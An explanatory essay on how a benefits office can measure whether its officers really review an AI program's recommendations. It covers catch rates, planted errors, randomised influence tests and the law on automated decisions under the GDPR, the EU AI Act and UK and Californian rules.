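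Planners who don't measure the catch rate have to assume one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of food benefits in the United States. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that an AI flags, and also tries 60% and 100%. These rates should be higher than in an office where every recommendation looks alike, because a flag tells the reviewer that something may be wrong, but 15% is still far below 60%. When the simulation combined AI flags with ordinary review, failed corrections did more harm than errors that the AI didn't flag. This was because cases without a flag could still get an ordinary review, but nobody looked at a flagged case again once someone had checked it.

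### Deciding a sample again

The office knows that its officers overrode 60 recommendations, but not that the program made 300 errors. It can estimate the number of errors by drawing a random sample of the year's cases and having experienced officers decide them again. These officers see the original documents, but not the recommendation, the drafted reasons, the outcome or the first officer's name. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which people agreed with the system, to look for rubber-stamping.

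If the program was wrong in 30 of 1,000 sampled cases, the office would estimate 300 errors in the whole year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 210 to 425. The sample would include only about six overrides, too few to estimate the catch rate reliably, so the office should also re-decide all 60 overrides from the year. If 45 were right, dividing 45 by the estimated 300 errors gives a catch rate of 15%, with a range of roughly 11% to 21%.

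At twenty minutes a file, the sample takes one officer about 330 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A smaller sample would take less time, but it would contain few errors, and the estimate would get less certain as the program improves and errors become rarer.

Mistakes by the second officers also inflate the estimate. If they get 1% of answers wrong, they will disagree with the program in about 39 of the 1,000 cases instead of 30, and the office will estimate 394 errors. The office can largely prevent this by giving the 39 files to a third officer, who sees both answers but not which one came from the program. This adds only 13 hours of reading.

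Blind re-decision can't reveal facts that are missing from the file. If the benefits form has no field for a sick relative, neither the first officer nor the second will know about one. To find such omissions, the office would have to phone the claimants in some of the sampled cases.

The office can also use the re-decided sample to compare three error rates: the officers' rate with the program, the rate if they had always followed it, and their rate without it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) similarly compared the quality of clinicians' decisions with the quality they would have reached by always following the AI, which it simulated from the answers of unaided clinicians. It also analysed several types of alignment with the advice separately. This would also make sense in a benefits office, because an override count includes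 both officers who reject a recommended cut and officers who halve it, even if the latter would not have made any cut without the recommendation.

### Planting errors

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong recommendation placed in a test case to see whether staff catch it. The office knows how many it planted, so it doesn't have to estimate the number of errors. If officers catch 30 of 200, the catch rate is 15%, give or take 5 percentage points. The margin comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

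1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05

The ICO's *Human review*, a page of audit guidance from the British regulator, recommends a version of this called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, to make sure that their input is meaningful. The team behind the Duolingo English Test, an online exam, has tested whether skilled reviewers catch false AI alerts about cheating, according to AI Engineer.

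No seeded error may reach a real claimant. If an office planted a false payslip in a real family's file, the officer might miss it because they weren't reading, and the safeguard behind them might also fail. The office should instead invent claimants, or use closed cases with the names and details changed, and have the case system block any letter or payment. One person should keep a list of the planted cases and confirm that each has been removed.

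Officers read more carefully when they know they are being tested, so planted cases are most informative when they look like ordinary cases and arrive in the ordinary queue. But planting too many would itself change how carefully officers check. In the earlier checking model, an officer stops checking when fewer than about 3.3% of recommendations are wrong. The program's own error rate is 3%. Adding 200 planted errors to 10,000 cases raises the rate to 4.9%, and if the officer notices, she starts checking again. To stay below the threshold, the office could plant only about 34 errors a year, which would widen the margin of error from 5 percentage points to 12.

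The result also depends on which errors the office plants. A payslip counted twice is easier to spot than a misread shift contract, so a test using only double-counted payslips would overstate how many errors officers catch. The office should copy errors that the blind sample has actually found, and report the catch rate for each type. It should not use the results to rank officers, because each officer sees too few planted cases. If ten officers share 200 cases, each gets 20, and an individual score of 15% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

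When a supplier admits that its tool had a fault, the office can find the affected files and count how many of the wrong recommendations officers corrected at the time. Researchers did this after a fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. The officers could not have prepared for such a test. Because the errors were real, the office must also reopen the affected cases and correct any wrong decisions.

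### How far advice moves an estimate

Some of the officer's answers are amounts, such as how much a family needs in a one-off hardship payment. She can be partly influenced by a recommended amount, which a catch rate doesn't capture. Researchers who study advice therefore use a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

If the officer first estimates €400, sees advice of €600 and settles on €550, the weight is 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75, because she moved three quarters of the way to the program's figure. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

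A high weight can be appropriate, because good advice deserves to be followed. The office learns more by comparing her weight for good advice with her weight for bad advice in test cases. If both weights are 0.75, she is not distinguishing good advice from bad. Averages can also hide different habits. A team in which half the officers ignore the program and half copy it has the same average as one in which every officer moves halfway towards the program's advice.

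The formula can give misleading results when the advice is close to the first estimate. An officer who starts at €400, sees €410 and settles on €420 has a weight of 2, although she changed her estimate by only €20. The measure also requires her to commit to a figure before she sees the program's, which she doesn't do in her normal work. She may be reluctant to abandon €400 once she has written it down, so the test could understate the program's usual influence.

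In a variant that avoids this problem, the office shows the same invented case to two randomly chosen groups, recommending €500 to one and €600 to the other. If their average answers are €470 and €540, the €100 difference in advice has produced a €70 difference in answers, so the influence is 0.7.

### Working without the program

In an unaided session, officers decide a set of cases with the program switched off, and the office scores the questions that have correct answers. This shows whether the officers could still do the work themselves. Ma and colleagues call for judging AI agents partly by whether users can still evaluate the agents' work. An office can test this by adding some finished decisions to the session for the officers to criticise.

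The scores are most useful alongside the catch rate. If officers get 90% of answers right without the program but catch only 15% of its errors, they can still judge but aren't doing so. If both figures are low, they may have lost the skill, or the new staff may never have had it. The office can tell which only if it has an earlier score, so it should hold a session before it introduces a program, or at least before the next upgrade.

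A single officer's results vary too much to be informative. An officer whose score drops from 36 out of 40 correct to 32 may just have had a bad day. If the average score of 20 officers drops that much, the decline is probably real, provided the two sets of cases were equally hard. But an average can hide a decline among the best staff. The Transmitter mentions a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used an automated tool. Six is a very small sample, but an office could easily check whether its own strongest officers show the same pattern.

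Decisions about the mother's excuse are harder to score because the office has no right answer to compare them with, but it can still test whether officers notice what matters. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes training exercises in which small groups identify the ethical issues in a realistic case, choose the most serious ones and justify the trade-offs they make. In its dilemma exercises, participants discuss conflicting views instead of searching for a single correct solution. The exercises are meant for people who design or review AI systems and are not tests, but an office could adapt them by giving officers a thick, unsorted file and asking which facts matter, what supports each outcome and what they would decide. Two assessors could then independently record whether an officer found the hospital letter and considered the family's side, without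 marking the officer down for refusing the excuse.

Even a perfect score shows only what officers can do when someone is watching, and they may be less careful on a Friday afternoon with thirty files left.

### Time and written reasons

The case system usually records when an officer opens a file and when she signs. A very short gap, such as nine seconds for a thick file, is strong evidence that she didn't read it all. A long gap proves little, because she may have left the file open during lunch.

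A fall in the average time is ambiguous too. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that helps security analysts sort through emails reported as possible fraud. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many fraudulent emails per minute as the control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Microsoft was testing its own product, and part of the gain came from the order in which the agent presented the emails. But the trial shows why an office should check accuracy before concluding that faster work is worse.

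It is more useful to check whether the time spent on a case varies with its contents. An officer who judges excuses should usually take longer over a file with a hospital letter than over one with three identical payslips. If she takes ninety seconds over each, she probably isn't reading the letters.

The access log can also help to explain a low catch rate by showing whether officers missed errors in files they opened or never opened the files. The catch rate is roughly the share of wrong cases that officers open multiplied by the share of errors they spot in those cases. Officers who open a quarter of the files and spot 60% of the errors in them have a catch rate of 15%, and so do officers who open every file and spot 15% of the errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists possible reasons why officers miss errors in files they open, including poorly designed interfaces, too little time and gaps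 in training.

The office can look for signs of where the officer's thinking came from by counting how many phrases or arguments in her written reasons also appear in the program's draft. The analysts studied by Herdagdelen and colleagues often repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent, so this comparison reveals more than checking whether she acknowledges the program.

Some overlap is harmless, because the officer and the program apply the same law, and she may have weighed the draft's argument and found it right. The office can use the reasons written by officers who re-decided cases blind as a baseline. If those reasons share 20% of their arguments with the program's drafts, and the reasons of officers who saw the drafts share 70%, the 50-point difference is probably the program's influence. Rewording the draft would not hide this influence, because the office counts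 arguments as well as words.

A reviewer can also check whether the officer mentions facts that are in the file but not in the draft, such as the hours at which the father needed care. If she does, she must have got them from somewhere other than the draft. Turner wants to be able to explain how an analysis might change under alternative choices before putting his name on it. Similarly, the office could occasionally ask the officer what would have led her to decide the other way. Someone who has judged the case can usually answer at once, but an officer who writes fluently might invent an answer, or another AI tool could write one for her.

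### Influence on judgement calls

None of the error counts apply to the question of whether nursing a father is a good reason for reporting income late. The office can still find out how much the program affects the officers' answers, by using the method that Herdagdelen and colleagues used with their analysts. It takes test cases in which both outcomes are defensible. For each one, a coin flip determines whether the program argues for accepting the excuse (option A) or refusing it (option B). The influence is then

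I = P(A when the program favours A) − P(A when the program favours B)

where P is the probability that the officer chooses A. If officers accept 80% of the excuses when the program favours accepting and 30% when it favours refusing, its influence is 50 percentage points. The coin flip is the only systematic difference between the two groups of cases, so the gap must come from the program's preference or from chance.

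People often quote the following rate instead, which is the share of cases in which the officer ends up on the program's side. When the program favours A, following it means choosing A. When it favours B, following it means not choosing A. If the two groups count equally, the following rate is

F = ½ × P(A when the program favours A) + ½ × [1 − P(A when the program favours B)] = ½ + ½ × I

Rearranging this gives

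I = 2F − 1

In the example, the officers follow the program in 75% of cases, which gives an influence of 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, or 50 points. The analysts' following rate of 86% gives an influence of 72 points. A following rate of 50% means no influence.

The formula depends on the equal weighting. Suppose that officers accept 90% of excuses whatever the program recommends, and that it recommends accepting 80% of them. They agree with it in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of cases. The formula would give an influence of 48 points, although the program has none. An office therefore can't calculate influence from the agreement rate in its ordinary records, where the program's recommendations are far from random.

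If no officer ever does the opposite of what the program recommends, an influence of 50 points means that the recommendation determines the outcome in half the cases. If some officers react against the program, they cancel out some of those who follow it, and the figure understates how many decisions the program affects. With 100 cases in each group, the margin of error is about 12 points. It will often be wider if a few officers decide all the cases, because one officer's decisions tend to be similar.

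The measure doesn't distinguish an officer who found the argument convincing from one who gave in. It measures the program's influence as configured for the test, so an office should use the wording its program normally uses. The office should also add a third group of cases with no recommendation to see what officers decide on their own.

### Why the coin should stay out of live cases

If the office ran this test on live cases, a family could lose its flat because of a coin flip. That would be hard to justify to the family, even if both outcomes were defensible. Which officer handles a case is already a matter of luck, but an office that knows this has a reason to reduce that luck rather than add to it. Asking claimants for permission would not solve the problem, because people who depend on the office for their rent may not feel free to refuse.

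The office should therefore run the test on closed or invented cases. It owes the officers fair treatment too. They can agree in advance that some cases over the coming year will be tests with altered advice, without learning which ones. Afterwards, the office should tell them what it did and show them the results. It should use those results to assess the process, not to discipline individuals, and keep the access logs no longer than necessary, because they record people's working habits in great detail.

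An upgrade lets the office study real decisions without flipping a coin. For a few weeks, it can keep running the old version without showing anyone the output, and find the files on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the old version accepts a certain kind of excuse and the new one refuses it. If officers accepted 85% of such excuses before the upgrade and 40% after it, while their decisions on other excuses did not change, the upgrade is probably the cause. This is weaker evidence than a coin flip would give, since a new guideline or a change in who applies could have the same effect, but the office doesn't have to alter anyone's case for the test.

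### Which questions the program now answers

A program's error rate can stay the same when it takes over questions that people used to answer. The office should therefore keep a log of who or what answers each question in a typical case, and update it with every new version of the program.

| Question | First version | Current version | Is there an answer to check against? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
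| What did the household earn in March? | Program | Program | Yes |
| Which facts in the letters matter? | Officer | Program selects, officer may add | No |
| Was nursing her father a good reason? | Officer | Program recommends, officer confirms | No |
| What reasons does the mother receive? | Officer | Program drafts, officer signs | No |

In this example, the program decided the only question with a checkable answer from the start, and every question it has taken over since is a judgement call. An accuracy report would not show that. Anthropic applied the same basic idea in its research on coding sessions, which separated decisions about what to do from decisions about how to do it.

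The log should also cover questions that nobody answers any more. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), describes an official who used to assess a family's finances by talking to them at home, until an online form replaced the conversation. The official could have noticed an empty fridge, but the form leaves that out, so neither the program nor the official considers it. The AP suggests asking whether assessors have more information than the algorithm, and whether they can take account of circumstances that it doesn't. The officers should help fill in the log, because a manager may wrongly believe they still read every letter.

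A log shows only how the office formally divides the work. "Officer confirms" could mean half an hour's thought or one click, so the office still needs the other measurements.

### Repeating the measurements

Each upgrade can change both the program's errors and the officers' habits, so the office should measure shortly before an upgrade and again some months after it. One measurement soon after the upgrade is not enough, because habits may keep changing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Officers could instead be careful with a new version at first and become less careful as they get used to it.

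Small changes will be hard to detect. If the catch rate falls from 30% to 15%, two tests with 200 planted errors each will almost certainly reveal a decline, but a measured fall from 20% to 15% could easily be due to chance. The office should reuse some types of planted error in every test to keep results comparable, and add new types based on the latest version's real mistakes. Without the new types, the test would gradually come to measure whether officers can spot faults that the supplier removed years ago.

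### When people work to the measure

Suppose the manager decides that the 0.6% override rate is too low and demands 3%. The officers now need 300 overrides instead of 60. If they pick the extra 240 at random from the cases they used to accept, they will correct about 6 errors and overturn about 234 correct recommendations. The override rate meets the manager's target, but claimants receive about 498 wrong decisions instead of 270.

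*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends combining the rate with reviews of individual cases. It also warns that a low number of appeals can be misleading. People may stay silent because they don't know how to complain or fear that it will count against them, so an office could reduce its appeals by making the form harder to find. The paper suggests also looking at how accessible the procedure is, how long it takes and how often it leads to a correction.

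Officers and managers can game other measures too. Officers can leave files open to lengthen their times, or warn one another about a planted case with an odd surname. Managers can choose easy seeded errors. The best protection is probably to have someone outside the department choose the cases and keep the results, and to leave the figures out of pay and promotion decisions. Using several measures at once also helps. An officer can easily meet an override quota by overturning recommendations at random, but this raises the share of correct recommendations she overturns.

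### Checklists and tests

Regulators face the same problem from outside the organisation. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of finding out whether people oversee an AI system effectively. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether staff have had training, whether they know about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but an office could tick every box and still have a catch rate of 15%. An auditor can instead test whether people detect wrong outputs and override them correctly, which requires time and expertise in running experiments. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

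Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using tests where a checklist gives no clear result. That seems sensible for an office with a small budget, but a benefits office should not treat a fully ticked checklist as a clear result, because most of the failures described here would not show up on it.

They also point out that some requirements have no clear right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify in hindsight whatever it had done as the best option. It can partly guard against this by writing down, before it measures anything, what result would worry it. A head of department who has committed herself to investigating any catch rate below 50% can't later decide that 15% is normal for the sector. Choosing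 the threshold is itself a judgement call that depends on how much harm an error does, so she should explain her choice openly.

### A sequence of checks

An office that has never measured any of this could proceed in the following order, starting with what costs least.

1. List the questions in a typical case, who answers each one now, and which have an answer to check against. Ask the officers to correct the list.
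2. Write down which results would prompt an investigation, and appoint someone outside the department to hold the data.
3. Take the override rate, the time per decision and the share of files opened from existing records. Look for the impossible, such as a day with forty decisions and six opened files.
4. Re-decide every override and a random sample of all cases, blind. Calculate the catch rate, the share of correct recommendations that officers overturned, and the number of decisions that ended up wrong.
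5. Plant errors in invented cases if the sample contains too few real ones, or too few of a serious type. Make sure that the system blocks every resulting letter and payment.
6. Hold an unaided session. Compare the scores with the catch rate to see whether officers have lost the ability to judge or have stopped using it.
7. For judgement calls, randomise the program's preference in closed or invented cases and calculate its influence. Compare the officers' written reasons with the program's drafts.
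8. Repeat steps 1 and 3 at every upgrade. Repeat the rest when the program starts to answer a new kind of question, when many staff have changed, or when the cheap figures move without an obvious reason, and at least once a year even if nothing seems to have changed.

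## Whether oversight rules and workplace design bring judgement back

If an office finds that its officers catch only 15% of the program's errors, it can try to get them to use their own judgement again, or it can admit that the program decides. It has a legal reason to choose, because people in the EU, Britain and California have extra rights when no human really took part in a decision about them.

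### When a signed decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person must still be able to give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

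A cut in housing support has legal effects, but an officer signs it, so it may not count as a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. If any signature made a decision human, an office could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to approve the system's decisions without reviewing them.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed a similar loophole in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weighting secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

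The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that the woman otherwise could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender could not have given one because lenders generally don't know how the score is produced. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations even if nobody invokes it.

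The benefits office's case differs from SCHUFA because the same authority runs the program and signs the letter, whereas the Court tied its ruling to cases with a separate scoring agency. The mother's lawyer could still argue that the recommendation played the "determining role" the Court looked for, because officers accept 99.4% of recommendations. But that figure can't show whether the officers read the files, so a court would need better evidence, such as the access log.

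The office could also start breaking the law without noticing. When it bought the program, its officers decided every case, so Article 22 did not apply. If a court goes by what officers actually do, the article starts to apply once they stop reading the cases, even though no one has changed the procedure.

The mother's excuse involves a hospital letter about her father, which contains health data. Article 22 also bars automated decisions based on health data, unless there is explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. A program could treat her unfairly if it ignored the letter, but using the letter might be unlawful unless an officer really made the decision.

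### What is in force in December 2026

| Law | What it requires | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts decisions based solely on automated processing | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively | Applies from 2 December 2027 to systems such as those that assess benefit claims |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Safeguards for significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement" | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 |
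| California's privacy regulations | Notice and other rights when technology replaces a human decision | In force, but firms have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to both EU laws in the Digital Omnibus package. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the sections of the Act that contain Article 14.

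The part on the GDPR is not yet law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the Commission's proposal would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but must still negotiate with the European Parliament. Until those talks end, the Court's interpretation of Article 22 continues to apply.

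Britain has loosened its own version of Article 22. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for health data and other sensitive information. These rules apply when a decision lacks meaningful human involvement, which usually means involvement by a person with the authority, competence, information and time to change the decision. The Act leaves most of that definition open. It requires only that anyone assessing human involvement consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

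California's regulations are more specific. A human reviewer counts only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This comes closest to a test of what the reviewer actually did. But the regulations cover businesses' decisions, such as those on loans, jobs or housing, so they would not protect a claimant at a public benefits office.

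Article 14 of the AI Act mainly regulates how suppliers build their systems. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is an unusual requirement in a law. Awareness may not be enough, since even physicians trained to spot ChatGPT's errors remained vulnerable to them.

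*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) criticises the article as a loose collection of items. The article names automation bias but not exhaustion or low motivation, and it requires overseers to understand a system's output but doesn't mention its input. An officer could understand the output "cut" and still not know that the program had counted a payslip twice.

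### Whether oversight rules protect claimants or the program

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that requiring human oversight can do harm. He found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems, and let suppliers and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

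In the benefits office, for example, a councillor might object that the program handles excuses badly. The head of the office could satisfy the councillor by replying that an officer makes every decision. The office might then buy a program it could not have defended on its own merits. If a family later lost its flat, the office could blame the officer who signed the decision.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight". Before an agency adopts an algorithm for a decision, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

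Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but warn against giving up on oversight before anyone has said what would make it effective. They propose four conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for effective oversight.

| Condition | Meaning | How the officer could fail it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | She can change the outcome | The letter goes out before she can stop it |
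| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation | She has not read the mother's letter |
| Self-control | She can choose what to do and carry it out | The work is so dull that her mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to do the job properly | She only wants to clear the queue |

On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If an office puts an officer's name on letters she has no time to check, then she is not fully responsible for them and her oversight is not effective.

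The four conditions define the job of oversight, but they don't refute Green's claim that people usually can't do it. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, and cite the Allegheny County call workers among the successes. They also leave open how much knowledge or control is enough. But the two proposals fit together well, because Green wants agencies to prove that their oversight works, and the four conditions specify what they have to prove. The agency should bear the burden of proof because it, rather than the claimants, chose the program.

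The conditions are harder to apply to judgement calls. The analysts in Anthropic's trial could overrule the agent, had the data and apparently wanted to do good work, yet a coin flip largely determined their choices. Sterz and colleagues would probably say that the analysts lacked epistemic access, because advice makes people notice the information that fits it. If so, the office would have to change when and how an officer sees the program's advice, as well as giving her more time and authority.

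### An independent view before the advice

The office could hide the program's recommendation until the officer has read the file and recorded her own decision. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case before deciding partly countered the influence of the advice, although people liked the system less. But judging first did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial, and analysts who stated a preference before the agent gave its own often switched when the two differed, so forming an early opinion helps only if the person keeps it when she has good reason to.

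Having the officer record her own answer before she sees the program's recommendation wastes time on the payslips, because the program adds better than she does and she will probably be wrong if they disagree. It works much better for the mother's excuse, because the office wants a person's opinion and the record of her first answer shows whether the recommendation changed it. The screen could show the income calculation at once but hold back any view on the excuse until she has answered. If one case in ten depended on an excuse, reading those 1,000 files for twenty minutes each would take about 333 hours a year. The office could also send a case to a second officer whenever the first changed her mind after seeing the recommendation.

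Alternatively, the program could present the best case for accepting the excuse and the best case for refusing it, and recommend neither. The officer would then have to choose, and she would see the considerations that a one-sided draft leaves out. The agent in Anthropic's trial mostly argued one side. It might have had less influence if it had argued both, but the trial did not test this.

A program that argues both sides can still steer the reader by writing one argument better, putting it first, or leaving the hospital's letter out of both. An office could test the effect of order on invented cases by randomly changing which argument comes first and comparing the decisions. Arguing both sides also makes little sense for questions with a correct answer, such as whether to count a payslip twice.

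### Practice and time

Regular unaided work is meant to preserve the skill officers need when the program fails or a case is unusual, but there is little evidence on how much practice is enough. The Polish endoscopists still did some procedures without AI, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the decline, occasional unaided work did not prevent it.

Practice may work better if people also learn how the program fails. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who meet a system's errors in training can get better at spotting them later. An officer could decide one file in ten alone, then compare her answer with the program's before any letter goes out. She would see both her own mistakes and the program's, and her training would not lead to worse decisions for claimants. This suits work that a person may have to take over, such as diagnosis or an office's hardest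 cases, but there is little point in practising sums that nobody will do by hand again.

These measures don't help an officer who has forty files to clear by five o'clock. Green says in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that people who oversee algorithms "are on a tight schedule". Protected time has some of the best experimental support of any remedy, because volunteers in the flight-simulator experiment caught most of a steady system's misses when they had nothing else to do.

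But an officer with more time may not spend it on reading. If she counts only €500 of the loss from a wrong decision, as in the checking model, checking one of the 97% program's decisions is worth 0.03 × 0.6 × €500 = €9 to her. If the check takes €40 worth of time that she could spend clearing other files, she will skip it. The office would have to bring her cost below €9, for instance by reserving reading hours when she cannot close cases. That expense is easiest to justify when a mistake does serious and lasting harm, such as the loss of a home.

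She may also need a reason to care about the task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops, extends the four conditions to the design of jobs and screens. It suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make people more likely to have the right intentions. This seems plausible, but it is hard to make a job satisfying if it consists of confirming that a machine was right.

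Another obstacle, Sterz and colleagues point out, is that the person who oversees a system may also have to use it to meet her own targets. The benefits officer has both roles. The office could separate them by having a colleague without a caseload review a sample of her decisions.

### Reasons for following the program

The Home Office asks officials who use its IPIC tool to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation. Sterz and colleagues warn that a duty to report overrides can deter people from overriding when they are not sure they can justify it. The German Ethics Council suggested the reverse for public administration, where staff would have to justify following a recommendation instead of departing from it, but said only that authorities must examine whether this is suitable.

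The checking model gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the officer must write a paragraph whenever she disagrees with the program, which costs her €100, each error she catches is worth €400 to her and a check of the 97% program is worth €7.20. If she must instead write one whenever she agrees, catching an error saves her the paragraph, so it is worth €600 and a check is worth €10.80. A check still costs her €40, so on these figures incentives alone would not get her to open the files.

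The reversal might still work if officers had to read the file to write the paragraph. At present the program drafts the paragraph, so an officer could justify agreeing by pasting in the program's reasons. The office would have to hide the draft, or require a fact from the file that the draft leaves out. The writing would also take much longer. At five minutes a paragraph, officers would spend about 830 hours a year explaining the 9,940 recommendations they accept, compared with 5 hours if they explained only their 60 overrides.

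Officers might also disagree just to avoid writing. An officer who barely cared about the outcome could override a program that is right 97% of the time without reading anything, and she would be wrong 97% of the time. Requiring reasons for both answers removes that temptation, along with the current bias towards agreement. This rule suits decisions that take something away from a person and depend on judgement, where the office owes the person reasons anyway. For thousands of routine calculations, writing reasons would soon become a formality.

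### Automating the decision openly

If the office can't make its officers' review meaningful, it could tell claimants openly that the program decides, name a senior official who answers for the results, and offer an appeal to a person who can change them. In the EU, this would generally require a law that authorises it and includes safeguards. The CJEU says these safeguards include at least the right to human intervention, to express a point of view and to challenge the decision.

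On the office's current figures, claimants would lose little without the officers' review. The program makes 300 errors a year, and the review reduces wrong decisions to 270. An appeal system would do equally well if it corrected 30 errors without adding any. Claimants won't appeal errors in their favour, so if half of the 300 errors hurt families, one in five of those families would have to appeal and win to match the review.

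That may be too much to expect. According to the complaint against UnitedHealth, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. A mother who has just lost her housing support and is caring for a sick father may not have the energy to fight a letter. The German Ethics Council says that authorities must effectively guarantee people's rights to inspect decisions and object to them, and that this may require new procedures and institutions. In the benefits office, a real appeal would need at least the following:

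- The cut waits until the appeal is over.
- The letter explains which of the mother's data the program used and how.
- The reviewer hears the mother and decides without seeing the program's recommendation.
- The named official also has a random sample of cases decided again, to find errors that nobody appeals.

The second requirement has support in EU law. Mondaq reports that the Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025) that an organisation must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Under California's regulations, a firm does not have to let people opt out of certain automated decisions if it lets them appeal to a qualified human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result.

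Open automation also helps settle who is responsible. The named official can't say that an officer decided, so she has a reason to study the program's errors. Open automation would also give a council or parliament a definite proposal to approve or reject, as Green wants. Appeal reviewers would keep using their skills, because they would decide real cases from scratch.

This approach suits questions with a correct answer, such as whether a household's income passed the limit in March, especially if the office can easily reverse a mistake. In the study by Faas and colleagues, drone overseers felt less responsible when they had no real choice. The researchers suggest that what overseers know and can influence may matter less when their job is mainly to improve performance than when it is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes.

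An office can also handle some checkable cases differently from others. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the program proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability chosen in advance. If the set has only one answer, the program decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Restricting people to the set made their choices more accurate on some tasks. But the method can't offer the same guarantee for the mother's excuse, because that case has no correct answer.

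Germany's general law on administrative procedure similarly lets authorities fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement. The German Ethics Council also holds that the more strongly a decision affects someone's legal position, the more the authority has to consider the individual case. An office that followed both principles could openly let the program determine the mother's income and close the case if she was under the limit. If she was over it, an officer with enough time would hear her excuse and decide before seeing any recommendation.
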